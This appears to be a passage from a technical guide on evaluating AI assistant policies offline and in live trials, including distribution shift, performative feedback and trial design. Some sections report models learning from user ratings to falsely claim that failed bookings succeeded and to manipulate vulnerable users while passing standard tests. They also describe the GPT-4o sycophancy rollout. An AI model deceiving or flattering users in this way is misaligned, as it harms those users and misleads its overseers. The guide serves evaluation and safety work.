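$$V_{\text{dep}}-V_{\text{log}} = \sum_x \big[D_\pi(x)-D_{\pi_0}(x)\big]\,v_0(x) \;+\; \sum_x D_\pi(x)\,\big[v_\pi(x)-v_0(x)\big].$$

The first sum is the effect of a different mix of users and requests, and the second is the effect of people reacting differently to the same answers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the same distinction for news recommendation, where inflammatory articles can drive moderate readers away or change what the remaining readers want.

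In a new hypothetical example, half of the logged requests are routine and half are difficult. Releasing the candidate policy would raise the difficult share to 70%.

| | Routine requests | Difficult requests | Average at 50% difficult | Average at 70% difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.548 |
| Candidate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The candidate's estimated value from the log is 0.65, which is 0.03 higher than the 0.62 that the logging policy earns today, but the candidate would earn only 0.59 after release. With an effective sample size of 10,000, the 95% interval around 0.65 would run from about 0.641 to 0.659. That interval is accurate only for the mix of requests before release.

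No held-out split can reveal the problem. Releasing the candidate might raise the difficult share to 70% or leave it at 50%. Because the candidate has not yet run, the logs have the same distribution in both cases, and so does any score computed from them, however long the logs are. A time-based split can detect drift that happened under the logging policy, but not drift that the candidate has yet to cause.

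The candidate is at least as good on both types of request, and its average falls because people trust it with harder work, so the lower average does not prove that the release is a mistake. If users kept their routine requests and added difficult ones, every 100 requests today would become about 167, and successes would rise from 62 to 98. The developer has to decide whether the goal is success per request or total useful work, and should report results by type of request in either case.

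### Users who adapt, arrive or leave

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a similar example in which users ask two models to draft emails. Both models produce a usable first draft 90% of the time, but one writes excellent drafts far more often, so its users try harder requests next. That model succeeds on 72.2% of second requests, compared with 83.3% for the other, although it does at least as well on each type of request. The paper shows that offline tests on a shared set of prompts and live A/B tests converge to different quantities, so they can disagree no matter how much data each has.

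Adaptation can also hide an improvement. People who have learned that a model fails at a task stop asking it to do that task. If a candidate raises success on such a task from 0.30 to 0.70, but only 1% of logged requests involve it, the overall gain estimated from the log is 0.004.

The average approval rate can rise simply because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose half of the users approve of 90% of answers and the other half approve of 40%, for an average of 65%. If half of the less satisfied group leaves, the average rises to about 73%, even though no answer has improved.

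Evidence on the size of such changes is limited. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individual habits hardly changed, with messages becoming 6% to 10% more complex and task completion rising by at most 2%. The whole population changed about three times as much, mainly because new users differed from earlier ones. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The study did not compare policies, so it shows how fast traffic can change but not how much of the change any release caused.

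*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) comes closer to studying a release. It compared the wording of 246 users before and after they moved from GPT-3.5 to the newly available GPT-4, and found a significant difference. Because these users chose to switch, a new interest or task could explain part of the difference. Changes in prompts matter because a model that performs well on the old prompts may not do so on the new ones. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that instruction-following ability learned from one set of real prompts did not automatically transfer to prompts from other periods or groups of users.

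### Memory and personalization

An assistant with memory writes part of its own future context. The log contains memories that the logging policy stored, so a candidate tested on that log uses those memories. After release, the candidate gradually replaces them with its own.

What a system stores can affect the quality of its answers. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five language models on synthetic conversations in which users expressed misconceptions. Models were more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy) when they used a memory system than when they were given the earlier conversations directly. The step that extracts memories from a conversation contributed substantially to the increase. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models generally agreed with users more when given stored user profiles, but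 Llama 4 Scout did not.

A developer can rerun the candidate's extraction step on old conversations and score the candidate with the resulting memories. This captures differences in what the two policies would store from the same conversation, but not memories from conversations that only the candidate would have had.

### When one user's policy affects another user

Most of the estimates described so far assume that a user's outcome does not depend on which policy other users get. The assumption fails when users learn from one another or compete for something scarce. Statisticians call this interference. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a recommended driving route that becomes congested because many people take it.

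Suppose 1,000 users a day ask a booking assistant for one of 600 appointments. The developer gives a faster candidate policy to a random half of them and keeps the logging policy for the rest. The candidate gets appointments for 350 of its 500 users, and the logging policy gets them for 250 of its 500. The candidate appears to be 20 percentage points better, but releasing it to everyone would not increase bookings, because there would still be only 600 appointments. An off-policy estimate from a log randomized in this way would contain the same error.

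One remedy is to randomize whole groups, such as cities or companies, so that people who affect each other get the same policy. This assumes that little interference crosses group boundaries, an assumption that fails if users can book in the next city. Randomizing groups also reduces precision. With $m$ users per group and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes in the same group, the variance is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. For 2,000 users in groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the experiment is about as informative as one with 580 independent users.

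Another remedy is to randomize periods, switching the whole service between policies every hour or day. This handles competition within a period, but it assumes that the effects of one period end before the next begins, or that the developer discards the rows from the transition. Slow adaptation violates this assumption. In the example with difficult requests, suppose traffic takes a week to move halfway to its new mix. If the policies alternate daily, the difficult share will settle near 60% on both policies' days. The candidate will average 0.62 and the logging policy 0.584, so the candidate will appear better by 0.036, although a full release would lower the average from 0.62 to 0.59.

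Randomizing individual users can fail in the same way if the shift comes from new users. A candidate policy's reputation may attract people with difficult tasks, but random assignment divides them evenly between the two policies. This is a serious possibility because new users accounted for most of the change in the Bing Copilot results. Randomizing by region or company would detect the shift only if reputations stayed local and the experiment ran long enough for them to develop.

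### Retraining on data the system produced

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that influence the outcomes they predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If a model with parameters $\theta$ leads to data from $D(\theta)$, then retraining chooses

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big],$$

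where $\ell$ is the loss. The new model can do well on held-out rows from $D(\theta_t)$, but its deployment produces $D(\theta_{t+1})$.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with long predictions. If $s(x)$ is the watch time due to the video's own quality and $b$ is the extra time per predicted minute, retraining with a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions gives

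$$f_{t+1}(x) = \frac{s(x) + b\,f_t(x)}{1+\delta}.$$

With $s=2$ minutes, $b=0.5$ and no penalty, the prediction goes from 2 to 3 to 3.5 and settles at 4. Until then, each version fits its training log but is too low once deployed. If $b$ is 1.2, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt proves that the process converges when $|b|<1+\delta$, so a penalty of $\delta=0.5$ makes them settle, at 6.7 minutes. People would then watch for 10 minutes, so the prediction would stay 3.3 minutes too low.

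The settled predictions still rank videos by quality if $b$ is the same for all of them, but may not if $b$ varies. A video with $s=2$ and $b=0.5$ settles at 4 minutes, while a worse video with $s=1.5$ and $b=0.8$ settles at 7.5 minutes. Both predictions would match held-out data from the settled system, but those data would not show that promotion had put the worse video ahead.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, specifically if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss and $\beta$ limits how quickly the loss's gradient changes. The resulting model is stable, meaning that further retraining returns the same model, but another model might have a lower loss after deployment.

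Feedback also affects the error bars. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that an estimation error in one model changes the data used to train the next, so uncertainty passes from release to release. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes feedback loops in which certain groups make up less and less of the training data and can eventually disappear from it. Hardt notes that models trained on their own generated text can degrade in quality over repeated rounds, but that adding fresh real data or keeping the old real data can stabilize training.

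### Selection that rewards changing the users

Repeatedly selecting policies on live results can favor those that make users easier to please. This can't happen in a single offline comparison, because a candidate policy can't change a log that already exists.

Krueger and colleagues tested the effects of selecting learners by accuracy in a simulated news recommender. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users became more or less loyal depending on how well the top article suited them. The experiment compared ordinary training with a method that ran 20 learners at once and regularly replaced the least accurate 20% with copies of the most accurate. Selection raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and shifted the user base sooner. These effects on users were built into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection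 can exploit them, not how large they are on real platforms.

Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence on users would benefit its rivals. This worked in two very simple tests but failed in the recommender.

Training on user feedback can reward manipulation more directly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behavior in users who would reward it with a thumbs-up. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize and target them while treating the others normally. Standard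 tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial increase in either.

The vulnerable users' descriptions contained clear cues, and the simulation was designed to make their feedback exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how common such manipulation would be with real users. OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests that the concern also applies to deployed systems. A held-out set of user ratings cannot reveal the problem, because the manipulated users give high ratings. The developer needs another measure of the outcome, such as whether the booking exists, and separate results for vulnerable groups.

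### Modeling how the environment responds

If past data show how actions change the environment, a developer can try to forecast the candidate policy's effect. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why this is difficult with a robot that earns 8 points a day by walking or 10 by running. Running wears out the motors, which lowers later rewards for both. If the robot mostly ran while the data were logged, the estimated value of walking declines, even though walking does no damage.

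Their method, OPEN, uses importance weights to estimate the candidate's value $J_i$ in each past period $i$. It then predicts each period's value from the one before, weighting the rows a second time to correct for the fact that another policy caused the change between periods:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[J_{i+1}\mid J_i=j\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_i\,\hat J_{i+1}\mid M_i=m\big].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the product of all the weights in period $i$, and $m$ is a state of the environment in which the candidate's value is $j$. Noise in the estimates of $J_i$ would make the trend look too flat, so OPEN first smooths each estimate using the one from the previous period.

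In simulations, the bias of ordinary weighted estimates grew as the environment changed faster. OPEN usually did better, though its variance could still be high when change was rapid. The method assumes that the environment always responds to actions in the same way, that the candidate's current value captures everything relevant about its state, and that the log has overlap. OPEN multiplies weights over two whole periods, so they would usually be unusable for an assistant with many turns per period.

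A developer could instead study how traffic changed after earlier releases, but would then be limited by the number of releases. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. In the watch-time example, Hardt can recover $b$ from two retraining steps, since $(3.5-3)/(3-2)=0.5$. This works only if the feedback stays constant, nothing else changes in the meantime and sampling noise is negligible.

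### Simulating the users

Developers can test a candidate policy on simulated users before any real person sees it. The resulting forecast is right only if the simulated users react as real users would, including in what they ask for next.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of similarity to human behavior and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the simulator could change an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, three times the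 gap between the two policies in the example. Simulated users were also worse stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

Using the same simulator for both policies cancels some of the error, but not if the simulator reacts more realistically to one policy than to the other. Both studies also assigned tasks to participants, so they don't show whether simulators can predict which tasks people would choose after a release. A developer could test this by simulating an earlier release and comparing the predicted mix of requests with the real one.

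### Bounding the shift, and when small changes are safe

Without a good forecast, a developer can ask how large a shift would have to be to reverse the decision. Li proves that the comparison on the old mix of requests and the comparison after deployment favor the same policy if

$$|\tau| \;\ge\; \mathrm{TV}\times\Big(\max_S \mu(S)-\min_S \mu(S)\Big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the estimated gain on the old mix, $\mu(S)$ is the candidate's average reward on requests of type $S$, and $\mathrm{TV}$ is the share of traffic that moves from one type to another. In the example, $\tau$ is 0.03 and the right side is $0.20\times 0.30=0.06$, so the condition fails. The candidate's lead is safe only if less than 10% of traffic moves. Li suggests estimating the likely shift from earlier releases and using a cautious lower bound for the gain. If that bound were 0.02, the limit would fall to about 7%.

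The types must be fine enough that each policy performs equally well on all requests within a type. If the developer classified requests only as "writing" or "coding", a move from routine to difficult writing would not count as a shift. Earlier releases are also a poor guide to a candidate with a major new ability. The bound covers only changes in the mix of requests, so if people might also react differently to the same answers, the gain must be large enough to offset that effect too.

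A natural reply is that most releases are small changes, which should cause only small shifts. Perdomo and colleagues state the assumption behind this as

$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|,$$

where $W_1$ measures how far the data move and the right side is $\varepsilon$ times the size of the change to the model. If moving the data by one unit changes the policy's value by at most $L$, the shift can cost at most $L\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$. The stickiness of individual habits in the Bing Copilot data gives this reply some support.

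But the gain from a small change is usually small too. Suppose the developer uses the candidate in a fraction $\lambda$ of interactions, and the difficult share rises in proportion, to $0.50+0.20\lambda$. The log predicts a value of $0.62+0.03\lambda$, whereas the true value is

$$0.62-0.042\lambda+0.012\lambda^2,$$

which is below 0.62 for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A smaller step loses less, but it is still a step in the wrong direction. For the ranking to be safe, the gain per unit of change must exceed $L\varepsilon$, so the response has to be weak relative to the improvement.

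The assumption also fails where users respond abruptly. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when the model's prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so with repeated retraining the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Real users may put up with slightly slower answers until the delay passes some limit, then leave in large numbers. If no earlier release came near that limit, past shifts will all look small, which gives false reassurance.

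## Confirming the choice with a limited live trial

The offline stage should end with two or three candidates. For each one, the trial team needs the estimated gain over the current system with its paired interval, and the overlap results, such as the effective sample size and the largest possible weight. The team also needs a list of what the log could not test: whether users will send the same kinds of request, whether they will react the same way over a whole session, whether the production software will behave like the test software, and whether the reward measures what the developer cares about. A live trial can test the first three, at least for effects that appear while it runs. It can test the last only if someone measures an outcome other than the reward.

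### Live rounds compared with logged rounds

In the simplest trial, the developer assigns users at random to the current system or the candidate and compares the average approval in the two arms. For an 80% chance of detecting candidate B's gain of 0.043 with a one-sided 5% test, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,(0.609\times 0.391 + 0.652\times 0.348)}{0.043^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

rounds, if each user contributes one. (If users affect one another, the developer has to randomize groups or periods instead, which takes more data.)

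| | True gain over the logging policy | Logged rounds, IPS | Live rounds in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.013 | about 13,400 | about 17,300 |
| Candidate B | 0.043 | about 26,000 | about 1,560 |

Live rounds are far more informative about B than logged rounds, because B uses way 3 in 80% of rounds and the logging policy used it in only 5%. Evaluating A takes fewer logged rounds than even one arm of the trial would need, because A stays close to the logging policy and pairing therefore removes much of the noise. The trial can't use pairing because its two arms contain different users.

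Logged rounds also already exist. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) notes that a live test requires engineers to bring the new policy up to production standard, wait days or weeks for a result, and risk giving users something worse. If B were 0.05 worse than the current system, 1,560 rounds would produce about 78 fewer approvals, which most developers could accept. But a coding agent that deletes a user's files in one run out of a thousand would probably do so once or twice in a trial of this size. For such a system, it makes sense to learn as much as possible from the log, replay and simulated tools before a live trial.

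The developer can reduce exposure by giving B a small share of traffic. With 5% of users on B, the trial needs about 800 rounds of B and 15,200 of the current system, which would have run anyway. It lasts about five times as long as an even split, but half as many people receive the untested policy. A trial this small gives little evidence about rare harms. Even 1,560 rounds of B with no harmful answers would be consistent with a true rate of about 1 in 520.

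### Using the overlap between the two policies

An ordinary A/B test ignores how often the two policies would have given the same answer. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, treats the whole trial as a log collected by a mixture of the two policies. With an even split, each reward, minus a baseline, gets the weight

$$\frac{\pi_B(a\mid x)-\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\tfrac12\pi_B(a\mid x)+\tfrac12\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

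An action that both policies choose equally often gets a weight of zero, because it adds noise without helping to distinguish them. Jeunen proves that, with the best baseline, the variance is never higher than that of the difference in averages. With a baseline of 0.60, the total number of live rounds falls from about 3,100 to 1,900 for B and from about 34,600 to 3,400 for A. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) reports that, on real data, a related estimator needed half as much trial data for the same rate of wrong choices.

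Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, also change which actions the trial takes. They prove that the best probability for each action is proportional to

$$|\pi_B(a\mid x)-\pi_0(a\mid x)|\,\sqrt{s(x,a)},$$

where $s(x,a)$ is the mean squared difference between the reward and its baseline or model prediction. For B, this gives about 47% way 1, 3% way 2 and 49% way 3, and saves only another 7% of rounds. The savings were larger in their simulations, which had 25 to 75 actions and a true gain of about 0.005. Their best design had 26% to 41% less mean squared error than the better of two methods that only optimized the split between the policies. With 10,000 rounds it still detected the gain less than 40% of the time, although it put the wrong policy ahead in only 5% to 13% of trials.

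These savings assume that users react to an answer the same way whichever policy produced the rest of the session, because the weights pool rows from both arms. The trial was supposed to test that assumption. In the earlier two-turn example, where a way-3 answer lowers approval of the next one, the arm averages would correctly put B 0.032 behind the logging policy, but the pooled estimator, with the same weights on both turns, would put the two almost level. I would be wary of sizing a trial by the pooled estimator alone if sessions have several turns.

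### Collecting a more useful log

The developer can also make the next log more informative by changing the logging probabilities. Raising way 3's probability from 0.05 to 0.20 and lowering way 1's by the same amount reduces the per-row variance of B's IPS score from about 8.07 to 1.74. B's effective sample size in 2,000 rounds rises from 155 to about 610, and showing that B beats the original logging policy takes about 7,750 logged rounds instead of 26,000. Moving another 0.15 from way 1 to way 3 would help less, lowering the variance only to 0.84.

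Exploring changes average approval by the difference in approval between the two ways, multiplied by the share of rounds that change. In the example, exploring raises average approval by 0.009 because way 3 is better. If users approved of only 40% of way-3 answers, exploring would lower average approval by 0.03, which is 60 fewer approvals in 2,000 rounds.

When a single bad action can do serious or irreversible harm, as in advising someone in a crisis, setting a drug dose or having an agent make a payment, the system should randomize only among actions that reviewers already consider acceptable in that context. Evaluating a candidate policy that would choose other actions in these cases requires evidence from outside the log.

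A log designed for one comparison may also work poorly for the next. Gupta and Maji's formula uses way 2 in only 3% of rounds, so a later candidate that used way 2 in 80% of rounds would have weights of about 24. As a safeguard, they choose uniformly at random in 5% of rounds, which would lower those weights to about 17.

### Choosing which candidate to try next

With many finalists, an equal share of live traffic for each wastes rounds on poor ones. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, use the offline scores as a starting point and update them after each live episode. Their model, a Gaussian process, assumes that policies which act alike have similar values, so a result for one candidate also changes the estimates for its close relatives. The next policy to run is the one with the highest

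$$m_k + \sqrt{\beta_i\,\Sigma_{kk}},$$

where $m_k$ is the current estimate of policy $k$'s value, $\Sigma_{kk}$ is its variance and $\beta_i$ sets how strongly the method favors uncertain policies at step $i$.

In the example, 2,000 logged rounds give an IPS score for A that is as precise as about 760 live rounds, but a score for B that is only as precise as about 56. The method would try B first because B has both the higher score and the greater uncertainty. The published model gives every offline score the same error variance, which would fit poorly here. A developer who has computed standard errors could use those instead.

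Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, robot manipulation and Atari games, with 50 or 200 candidate policies. In the manipulation tasks, its regret was less than half that of purely offline selection within 100 episodes. Trying policies uniformly, without offline scores, did worse than offline selection at every budget they considered. On a real robot arm, the method did better than an already good offline ranking after fewer than 200 evaluations, though results varied widely between runs.

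However, some estimators, including importance sampling, ranked the control policies so poorly that ignoring their scores could give better results with 50 episodes. The method also favors uncertain policies, which the pessimistic rule avoids. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that a safety controller will stop a dangerous robot, but an assistant's users may have no such protection. Every finalist should pass the developer's safety checks before it can receive live traffic.

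### When to stop

The developer should fix the main outcome, the number of rounds and the stopping rule before the trial starts. Stopping early for a good result requires anytime-valid confidence intervals. The trial should cover whole weeks, because people use many systems differently on weekdays and weekends.

Stopping early for harm can't make a bad candidate more likely to pass. Halfway through the trial of B, with 780 rounds in each arm, the developer might stop if B is at least 0.03 behind. This rule would have about a 79% chance of stopping a candidate that is truly 0.05 worse, but only about a 0.1% chance of stopping the real B.

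Some trials collect preferences between two responses instead of separate ratings. For these trials, *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that concentrates on the most informative pairs and stops once the chance of a wrong choice is below a set limit. The paper also proves the minimum number of comparisons that any such procedure needs on average. With two policies and a 5% limit, the minimum is about 1,470 if people prefer the better policy's response 53% of the time, and about 5,900 if they prefer it 51.5% of the time. Another language model can act as the judge, but it may prefer a different policy than users do.

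### Checking the offline prediction

The live result also tests the assumptions behind the offline estimate. A simple measure of disagreement is

$$z = \frac{\hat\Delta_{\text{live}}-\hat\Delta_{\text{log}}}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{live}}^2+\text{SE}_{\text{log}}^2}}.$$

The offline gain should be estimated on untouched test rows, since selection optimism would otherwise make it disagree with the live gain. With 20,000 test rows and 1,560 live rounds in each arm, the standard errors of B's gain are about 0.020 offline and 0.017 live. The difference between the two gains would have to exceed 0.051 to be significant at the 5% level. Even if B's advantage had disappeared in live use, the check would detect this only about 37% of the time. Agreement in a small trial is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

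The developer can learn more by breaking the comparison down. The first step is to compare the current system's results in the live trial with the current system's log, which can be done without reweighting. A difference means that something besides the candidate has changed. Comparing results by turn can then show where a prediction failed. In the two-turn example, B's approval on first turns would match the predicted 0.652, but its approval on second turns would be 0.492 instead of the predicted 0.642.

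### How well offline estimates have matched live results

Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, compared offline estimates with 39 live A/B tests at the advertising company Criteo. They capped the weights at 100 because without a cap the intervals were too wide to support any decision.

| Estimator | Correlation with live gain | Share of predicted improvements that were real | Share of real improvements missed |
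|---|---|---|---|
| Capped IPS | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 28% | 64% |
| Self-normalized capped IPS | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 47% | 33% |
| Normalized within groups of contexts | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 53% | 28% |
| Normalized for each context | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 56% | 16% |

Capped IPS did badly because capping discards some of the reward, which made it underestimate every new policy. Normalizing replaces the missing reward with an average from the other rows, which works better when those rows come from similar contexts. Even with the best estimator, almost half of the predicted improvements were not real.

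Gilotte and colleagues consider missed improvements much worse than false alarms, because a false alarm leads to only one live test, whereas a missed improvement never reaches users. That is reasonable for product recommendations, but less so for an assistant or agent that could seriously harm someone during the test.

The replay forecasts for ChatGPT predict how often a model misbehaves, not how much users like it. Across 60 combinations of misbehavior and release, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Some of this correlation probably reflects stable differences between common and rare kinds of misbehavior, since reusing the previous model's rates also worked well for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues settled on the graders before release, which is worth copying. They also found that rates often varied more within one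 model's deployment than between successive models. A developer who compares the week before a release with the week after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the release, so a trial needs to run both policies at the same time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-run trial can still approve the wrong model if it measures the wrong outcome. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

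OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

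The A/B tests also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they had the same weakness as the new training reward. Adding users would only have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the flattery. Measuring sycophancy directly could have exposed the problem with a small sample. For instance, if an update raised the share of sycophantic answers from 2% to 6%, about 290 accurately graded answers per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI has not published the A/B results, so outsiders can't tell how large the apparent improvement was. OpenAI also said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which a brief trial would tend to reward as well.

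OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, allow behavior problems to block a release even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It used a sycophancy score as a training signal for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an offline sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users. The offline and live results agree well, but if the graders missed the same kinds of sycophancy as the training score, both results would look better than they should.

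### A reviewer's checklist

1. Did the system record the probability it actually used for each action, and do the weights average about 1 overall and within important groups?
2. Could the logging policy take every action the chosen policy would take, and is the effective sample size large enough to detect the smallest gain worth having?
3. Did the developer train, select and test on separate rows, with each user's rows kept together where new users matter?
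4. Did the developer choose the estimator and any weight cap without looking at the test scores?
5. How many policies and settings did the search try, and does the reported gain come from data that played no part in the search?
6. Does the paired interval for the gain over the current system rule out a loss that would matter?
7. Could the policy change later turns, stored memories or the mix of requests, and how large a change would reverse the decision?
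8. Did the developer set the trial's size, main outcome, stopping rule and harm limit in advance, and then follow them?
9. Did the trial randomize units that don't affect one another, and did it last long enough for users to adapt?
10. Do the live and offline results agree by turn, user group and type of request, and can the developer explain any gap?
11. Did the trial measure at least one important outcome that the training reward did not, and did people read a sample of the answers?
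12. Who can block the release if testers object, who will watch which measures afterwards, and how quickly can they restore the old system?
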